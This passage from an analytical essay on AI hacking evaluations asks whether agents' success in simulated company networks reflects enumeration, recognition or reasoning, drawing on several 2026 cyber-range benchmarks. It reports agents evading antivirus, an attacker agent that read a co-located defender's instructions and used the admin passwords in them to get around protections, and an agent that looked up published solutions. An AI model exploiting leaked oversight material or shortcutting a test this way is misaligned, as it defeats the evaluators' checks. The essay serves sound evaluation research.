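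At some point, though, starting a new run becomes a better use of tokens than extending the current one. AISI and Irregular found that as the budget grows, the average number of tokens used per success falls and then rises. They attribute the rise to runs that continue after a fatal mistake or down a fruitless path. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) reports a similar pattern on four benchmarks outside hacking, where fresh attempts eventually gained more than longer ones. Long runs seem to contain a good deal of unproductive persistence, which is not useful enumeration or reasoning.

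Other tests suggest that models can use extra tokens both to reason for longer and to try more answers. McFadyen and colleagues gave models more tokens on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions that the models answered without tools. Scores rose by 15.5 points when the models received feedback on whether each answer was correct, but by only 8.3 without it, so part of the gain came from guessing and checking. On 12 hard mathematics problems, scores rose by 11.9 points with feedback and 11.4 without, so that gain seems to come more from working longer on each problem. The researchers couldn't make the same comparison for hacking, because those tests always showed the models whether they had succeeded.

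In *Beyond Success Rate*, a larger budget helped an AI agent much more with attacking than with investigating attacks. DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 76.1% of Cybench's hacking tasks with a limit of $0.80 per task and 86.4% with a limit of $2.10. The same model also answered questions about attacks on a company by searching the company's security logs. Doubling the limit there, from $2.10 to $4.20, raised the number of tool calls from 4,450 to 4,938 but the score only from 73.0% to 73.9%. *Beyond Success Rate* explains that the extra money often paid for more searches after the agent had already missed the key piece of evidence. More searching doesn't help an agent that can't tell which evidence matters, whereas an attacker gets clearer feedback from the target because a correct password lets it in.

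Traces of hacking runs could settle the question if a reader noted when the agent first saw each fact it needed and when it used that fact. Suppose an agent succeeds after 40 million tokens. If it first saw the last password it needed at 39 million, it used the extra budget to find information. If it had seen every necessary fact by 8 million, its later actions would show what it did with the remaining tokens. It might have been trying every combination of the facts, or testing explanations and dropping those that failed. AISI's posts on budgets report success rates and completed steps but not these times.

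### Small errors over 32 steps

A model can also improve by making fewer mistakes. McFadyen and colleagues separate a model's *reach*, the tasks it can solve in at least two attempts, from its *reliability*, how often it solves the tasks within its reach. Newer models did better on both in the capture-the-flag tasks.

The per-step arithmetic from CyScenarioBench also applies to The Last Ones. The first version of Mythos Preview completed 3 of 10 runs. If each of the 32 steps succeeds independently at the same rate and one failure ends the run, that implies a success rate of 0.3^(1/32), or about 96.3%, per step. The later version completed 6 of 10, which implies 0.6^(1/32), or about 98.4%. A gain of about two percentage points per step therefore doubles the score. This requires cutting the error rate by more than half, from 3.7% to 1.6%, but a model could do that by mistyping fewer commands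 and losing fewer passwords.

AISI's reported averages give a rough check on these assumptions. With a 96.3% success rate per step, a model should complete about 18 steps on average, but the first version of Mythos Preview averaged 22. Its three complete runs account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps, so the seven failed runs must have averaged nearly 18 steps each, when the assumptions predict about 12. Claude Opus 4.6 fits the assumptions less well. Its average of 16 steps implies a success rate of about 95.3% per step and a complete run about 22% of the time, yet none of its ten runs was complete. Ten incomplete runs in a row would happen by chance about 9% of the time. Neither result is conclusive, but both suggest that failures cluster at particular steps late in the chain.

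If so, the doubled score could have a very different explanation. Suppose 31 of the steps never fail and one requires an inference the model makes in 30% of runs. The model then completes 30% of its runs, and to reach 60% it has to make the inference twice as often, so the improvement would come entirely from reasoning. The hard step might equally need a tool the model can't use well, or a page that is hard to find.

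Data from many tasks don't easily resolve this. METR, which measures how long a task AI agents can complete, plots their success against the time a person would need. The researcher Toby Ord suggested in 2025 that an agent fails at a constant rate for each minute the task would take a person, but in 2026 he concluded that the rate probably falls as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that a curve like METR's can't support the later conclusion, because differences between tasks can produce the same shape.

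Suppose half the tasks have a 1% risk of failure at each step and the other half have a 10% risk. An agent then completes ten steps in 63% of runs and 20 steps in 47%. Of the runs that complete the first ten steps, 75% complete the next ten. The success rate rises from 63% to 75% because most of the runs on hard tasks have already failed, which can make the agent seem more careful as it goes even though its risk per step on each task hasn't changed.

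Repeated runs of the same task help separate the two explanations. If failures were random slips, two runs of one task would often end differently. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which all the runs of a task had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. Many failures therefore seem to be caused by something about the task rather than by bad luck. However, METR's tasks are mostly about software, and a repeated failure could have any cause from a missing tool to a missing idea. Zhao's own estimates for five leading models in an older release of the data count against a constant or falling failure rate, but they depend on assumptions that can't be verified from the data. In a newer release, the result depends on how the human times were obtained.

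The most useful data on The Last Ones would be the steps at which failed attempts stopped. If they were spread along the chain, carelessness would be the likelier cause. If most were at one or two steps, readers could look up what those steps required. AISI has reported one such obstacle on another range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. The first version of Mythos Preview failed there because it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the network, before its skill with industrial equipment was tested.

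## Test designs that could tell the skills apart

A tester who knows where an agent got stuck still may not know which skill it lacked, but can learn more by changing one feature of the environment, running the same agent again and comparing the scores. Shao and colleagues did this on a small scale when they gave Gemini 2.5 Flash a hint about where to look. Testers could do the same with a whole simulated company.

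### Adding or removing one skill

The simplest change is to give the agent a full inventory of the company's pages, hosts, accounts and settings, including their contents, so that enumeration can no longer limit the score. If the score rises steeply, the original scenario largely tested enumeration, but if it barely changes, agents were failing for some other reason.

Designers can weaken recognition by replacing well-known products and their error messages with invented ones that behave identically. If Irregular's Bank Actuator challenge had used an invented framework, the agent would have had to search for the diagnostic page or read about it in the company's documentation. Designers have to write that documentation, or they will also remove facts that a reasoning agent needs. Renaming doesn't remove recognition altogether, because a password in the onboarding notes is a familiar mistake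 whatever the software is called.

To make a test require reasoning, its designers have to spread the facts so that none is sufficient alone, and make sure that nothing confirms a partly correct answer. Otherwise, even on a long attack path, the agent can work through one short list after another, as in the example with 200 places to look. The designers also have to limit the number of attempts, because a program can try a great many combinations.

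Decoys make indiscriminate checking less successful only if touching one carries a penalty. Suppose a company has one working password and 40 false ones, and trying a false one ends the run. An agent that tries them in random order succeeds in 1 of 41 runs, or 2.4%. If a false password delays the agent by only a second, the same agent succeeds nearly every time.

Tests with decoys can also end up measuring how well an agent recognizes decoys. Honeypots are decoy machines that defenders set up to attract and observe intruders. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) cites an agent that correctly identified open-source honeypots in 19% of cases, and in 97% once its prompt contained specific clues. In *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots*, Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026) mixed eight honeypots with 12 genuine vulnerable machines. They gave the attacking agent an ordinary program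 that compares each machine's responses with those of known honeypots and rejects the most suspicious machines before the agent tries to enter them. An agent with such a tool can avoid many decoys without drawing any conclusion about the company.

Finally, testers need baselines to show how much of a scenario simple methods can solve. One is a plain vulnerability scanner, perhaps with a script that tries every password the scanner finds on every login. Another is a novice who must follow a checklist without improvising, since even people who know little about hacking can reason. If these baselines do nearly as well as the agent, the agent's score is poor evidence of reasoning. This comparison would check for discriminant validity, which Irregular's post does not do.

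### One company in four versions

All the numbers in this example are hypothetical. A fictional freight company has 200 places to look, and one of them contains the password to an archive server that holds the agent's target file. The login page allows any number of attempts. Three imaginary agents each rely on a single skill:

- The enumerating agent opens places in random order and tries every password it sees. It can open 120 places before its budget runs out, so it succeeds in 60% of runs.
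- The recognising agent looks where companies usually leave such passwords, and picks the right place in 60% of runs.
- The reasoning agent works out from facts about this company where the password must be, and is also right in 60% of runs.

In the second version, each agent receives the contents of all 200 places at the start. The enumerating agent can now try every password and always succeeds. The other two still choose one password each, so their scores don't change.

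The third version has no inventory and uses invented product names. The recognising agent no longer has anything to guide its search, so it opens ten places at random and has a 5% chance of success. The other two agents do as well as before.

The fourth version uses the familiar names again but splits the facts across three pages. The file is on one of 20 servers, and opening it takes one of 25 accounts and one of 30 passwords. Together, the pages show which server, account and password belong together. The login page gives the same error whatever is wrong and locks the agent out after ten attempts.

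There are 20 × 25 × 30 = 15,000 combinations, so even if the enumerating agent has collected every item, it has a 10/15,000 = 0.07% chance of success. If familiar names let the recognising agent narrow each list to five candidates that include the right one, it has 125 combinations to choose from and a 10/125 = 8% chance. The reasoning agent needs three correct conclusions instead of one, so it succeeds in 0.6³ = 22% of runs.

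| Version (hypothetical scores) | Enumeration | Recognition | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Full inventory | 100% | 60% | 60% |
| Unfamiliar names | 60% | 5% | 60% |
| Split facts | 0.07% | 8% | 22% |

The reasoning agent's score falls by nearly two-thirds on the version that requires reasoning. A low score on that version is therefore weak evidence that an agent can't reason, and the tester has to compare it with the baselines' scores on the same version.

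Real agents mix skills. An agent that enumerates in half its runs and recognises in the other half would score 60%, 80%, 33% and 4% on the four versions. One that enumerates in half and reasons in the other half would score 60%, 80%, 60% and 11%. The two would score the same on the original and the inventory version, but the version with unfamiliar names would tell them apart. The difference would be smaller in practice, because an agent that stops recognising things will often fall back on searching.

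The tester would also need many runs. With ten runs of the version with unfamiliar names, the two agents would average about three and six successes, a gap that could easily be luck. With fifty runs, they would average 16 and 30, a gap much less likely to be luck.

### Tests that vary the hints

Some existing benchmarks already give agents different amounts of information about the same task. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *CyberGym*, collected 1,507 real flaws from 188 open-source software projects. The agent has to write an input that makes the vulnerable program crash but leaves the repaired version running. GPT-4.1, a model from 2025 that newer ones have since replaced, attempted the tasks at four levels of help:

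| What the agent receives | Success |
|---|---|
| The program's source code | 3.5% |
| Also a short description of the flaw | 9.4% |
| Also a record of where the program crashed | 13.1% |
| Also the repair and the repaired code | 17.1% |

The crash record is the closest of these to an inventory, because it names the functions, files and line numbers involved. It raised the score by 3.7 percentage points. The effect of the description is harder to interpret, because a description can include the flaw's approximate location, type and cause, which helps with both enumeration and recognition. The lowest score also understates how well the agent could search, because finding a different flaw that the repair left in place doesn't count. Even when given the repair, GPT-4.1 failed on more than four-fifths of the tasks, so most of the difficulty was in constructing the input.

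Remembering flaws from training seems to matter little here. Wang and colleagues compared each model's success rate on flaws disclosed before and after its training data ended, and found no significant difference for any of four models. GPT-4.1's rate fell from 9.7% to 5.6%, but it solved only eight of the later tasks, too few to show whether the drop was real. When given no description of the flaw, GPT-4.1 reproduced 5 of 142 later flaws, or 3.5%, the same rate as on the whole benchmark.

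Another experiment varied how much the model reasoned while keeping the environment the same. On 300 of the tasks, GPT-5 succeeded 7.7% of the time with minimal written reasoning and 22.0% with a high setting. Both settings allowed the same 100 rounds of action, so this is fairly good evidence that thinking before acting helped. But three other models gained only 1.6 to 3 percentage points from a similar change, and the setting with more thinking also allowed longer outputs.

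CyberGym's flaws come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that finds them by fuzzing, or feeding a program huge numbers of random inputs. Blind enumeration can therefore solve every task, though it may take months. A fuzzer with the agent's time limit would be a natural baseline.

AgentCyberRange separates the location of a weakness from its type more cleanly. Liu and colleagues tested six combinations of model and harness on 110 flaws in 15 web applications, and on eight simulated networks with 156 internal machines. In the table below, the GPT-5.5 column gives its average success over three attempts, and the last column averages the same measure across all six combinations.

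| Target | What the agent receives | GPT-5.5 | Six systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web | The site's address | 16.1% | 10.4% |
| Web | Also the vulnerable pages | 32.1% | 19.3% |
| Web | Also the type of each weakness | 33.0% | 20.4% |
| Network | The entry point | 31.7% | 14.8% |
| Network | Also a map of the network | 32.5% | 13.9% |
| Network | Also specific weaknesses and leaks | 46.3% | 23.0% |

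On the web applications, telling agents where to look nearly doubled their success, and also telling them what kind of weakness to expect added about one point. Enumeration seems to have held these agents back much more than recognition did. Part of the gain from knowing the location may just be saved effort, since an agent had 150 steps for an application with about seven flaws on average. Agents were also never told the type without the location, so the design doesn't measure how much knowing the type would help an agent that still had to search. About two-thirds of GPT-5.5's attempts failed even with both hints, for reasons that could include poor execution as well as poor reasoning.

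The map of the network, in contrast, made almost no difference. It showed which parts of the network connect, but only 43 of the 156 machines were on the attack path, and the agents still had to find out which ones. The final hint helped, but it combined named software flaws with misconfigurations and the locations of leaked passwords. It reduced the need for both enumeration and recognition, so the gain can't be divided between them.

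One failure is particularly relevant to simulated companies with internal wikis. After breaking into a wiki, the agents had to search it for a password to the company's code repository, then find a new flaw in an application whose code was stored there. Liu and colleagues report that the agents never searched the wiki systematically. None of the six systems completed this attack, and neither did PentestGPT v2, which Deng and colleagues designed to manage its search better. The last step may well have required reasoning, but the agents failed before they reached it.

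### Tests with noise and decoys

When Irregular and Wiz gave agents all ten of their web challenges at once, the agents also had to choose their targets. *CTFExplorer* (Rani, Milner and colleagues, 2026) uses a larger version of this design, with 40 vulnerable web services running side by side. The agents don't know which weaknesses the services contain. Rani and colleagues argue that tests with a single target can overestimate an agent's reasoning because they contain few distractions and dead ends.

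The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, captured 11 of the 40 flags and submitted two wrong ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro captured eight and GPT-5.2 seven, both without a wrong submission. These results don't show how much the distractions mattered, because Rani and colleagues didn't run the same 40 challenges one at a time. Their agent framework also removes much of the choice that the design is supposed to test. A first agent lists the services, and a dispatcher then sends a separate team to each one in turn. Every service also contains a flag, so checking them all is a good plan. The challenges come from existing competitions and public collections, so recall could also explain the successes.

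The benchmark's measure of reasoning is also imperfect. Each agent labels its own findings on a five-level scale that runs from identifying a service to demonstrating damage. An agent that recognises a familiar weakness and exploits it at once gets the top level without having reasoned about anything. Agents can also record which earlier finding led to each new one, including links between different services. These links come closer to showing how an agent combined facts, but they are still its own account, so researchers would need to read the traces to learn whether the links guided the attack. Recording more findings also doesn't necessarily mean capturing more flags, since GPT-5.2 recorded 1,569 findings and captured one fewer flag than DeepSeek V4 Pro, which recorded only 120.

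AgentCyberRange has decoys in a stricter sense, since its networks contain 113 machines that aren't on the attack path. Liu and colleagues found that agents spent many steps on machines with nothing to exploit, whereas an experienced tester would have set priorities. Agents also repeatedly triggered honeypots, though the paper doesn't give a count. The score depends on how many machines an agent takes over, so triggering a honeypot doesn't lower it directly. The instructions warned agents not to spend equal effort on decoys, so they supplied some of the judgement that decoys are supposed to test.

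Some of the networks have antivirus software, and in others a simulated defender reacts to suspicious activity. When the antivirus deleted a file that gave an agent access, the agent could alter the file and get back in. This shows persistence and technical skill. It might also show reasoning, if the agent worked out what had triggered the antivirus, but an agent that tried variations until one survived would get the same result. The effect of the defences on the score is unknown without an undefended copy of each network for comparison.

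### A defender that changes the network

Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, ran the same networks with and without a defender. Their defender is another AI agent, which can change passwords, close connections and block the attacker during the attack. A password the attacker found an hour ago may no longer work. The attacker was Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have since replaced.

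On two open-source test networks with no defenders, the attacker captured all 6 flags on one and 20 of 30 on the other. When defenders protected every machine, it captured none. On the larger network, though, the defenders had blocked connections so thoroughly that every server became unreachable, and no real company could work that way. Better reasoning would not have helped the attacker there, so its failure is not strong evidence that it couldn't adapt.

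A private commercial range that simulates a technology company is a more informative case. With no defenses in place, the attacker relied entirely on factory passwords, reused passwords and legitimate administrative tools, and in about four hours took over 11 of the 13 machines it discovered. A script that tried factory passwords and every password it found would be an obvious baseline.

When Claude Opus 4.6 also acted as the defender, it changed the passwords of the company's user accounts but left the factory password on the monitoring system. The attacker logged in there and found a new administrator password in a record of the defender's commands. The attacker still won, but took about 12 hours and ended with six machines.

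The defender created that password during the test, so the attacker couldn't have recalled it or guessed where the designers had hidden it. But searching logs for passwords is a familiar technique, and one record contained everything the attacker needed. The changed passwords made the attacker search again but didn't require it to combine facts.

The size of the defender's effect is also uncertain. In an earlier undefended session, the attacker also ended with six machines, partly because some workstations crashed. When a smaller model, alias2-mini, defended the same company without changing any passwords, the attacker took over 11 machines in under five hours, much as if there had been no defender. This suggests that the password changes caused the delay, but the comparison is between single runs, and the two defenders also differed in other ways.

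A second private scenario shows how misleading such comparisons can be. The attacker took over no machines when alias2-mini defended two linked organisations, but alias2-mini had put its firewall rules on its own computer and watched the wrong part of the network. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues attribute the result mainly to strong passwords and other protections already in place. The run with this defender also lasted less than five hours, whereas the undefended attack took about 48 hours over five sessions to succeed.

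A changing network is a good way to separate adaptation from knowledge of a fixed solution, but it doesn't separate reasoning from repeated enumeration. A better version would change one fact at a time, such as a password, and leave evidence of the change on a different page from the one that gives the old password. An agent that read both pages could drop the old password without trying it, while an agent that was only enumerating would have to try it and see it fail.

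### What the designs cost

Each alteration makes the company less realistic. Real attackers get feedback from login pages, meet familiar products and don't receive inventories. An agent that would reason well in a real company may do badly with invented software because the unfamiliar setting confuses it. Invented names could also help the agent tell that it is in a test.

New components can also create new leaks. In one of Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues' experiments, the attacker and defender shared a computer. The attacker read the defender's instructions, which contained administrator passwords for the whole network, and used the passwords to get around its protections. The researchers then moved the two agents to separate machines. Testers who compare versions of a company would have to check each version for such leaks, because a leak in only one could look like a difference in skill.

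Repeating long runs is expensive. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168, so fifty runs of each of four versions would cost about $34,000 at that price, not including the cost of paying the designers and reading the traces.

In a public training lab, one run in the Dynamic Cyber Ranges study reached 19 of 27 flags, but the agent had looked up published solutions, and the researchers could verify only 14. The commercial scenarios avoid this problem because they are private, but that also prevents outsiders from checking whether the password changes worked as described. Testers could publish each scenario with its traces after retiring it. Outsiders could then check old results, although the testers would have to keep building new scenarios.

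A test that isolates reasoning may also be worse at predicting real attacks. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that enumeration is enough to break into 70% of companies, that another 10% require reasoning, and that the rest are secure. Model A succeeds at 90% of the first group and 20% of the second, so it breaks into 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 65% of all companies. Model B succeeds at 60% of each group, so it breaks into 0.8 × 0.6 = 48%. A test of reasoning alone would rank B first, although B is the greater danger only to the second group and A breaks into more companies overall.

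CyberGym gives some evidence that a mixed test can be useful for prediction. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 look for unknown flaws in the current versions of 431 software projects. GPT-4.1 found seven and GPT-5, which also scored higher on the benchmark, found 22. Two models are too few to establish how well the benchmark predicts such discoveries, and GPT-5 may have done better at both tasks through any mixture of skills. That mixture may not matter to a software maintainer who wants to know which model will find more flaws.
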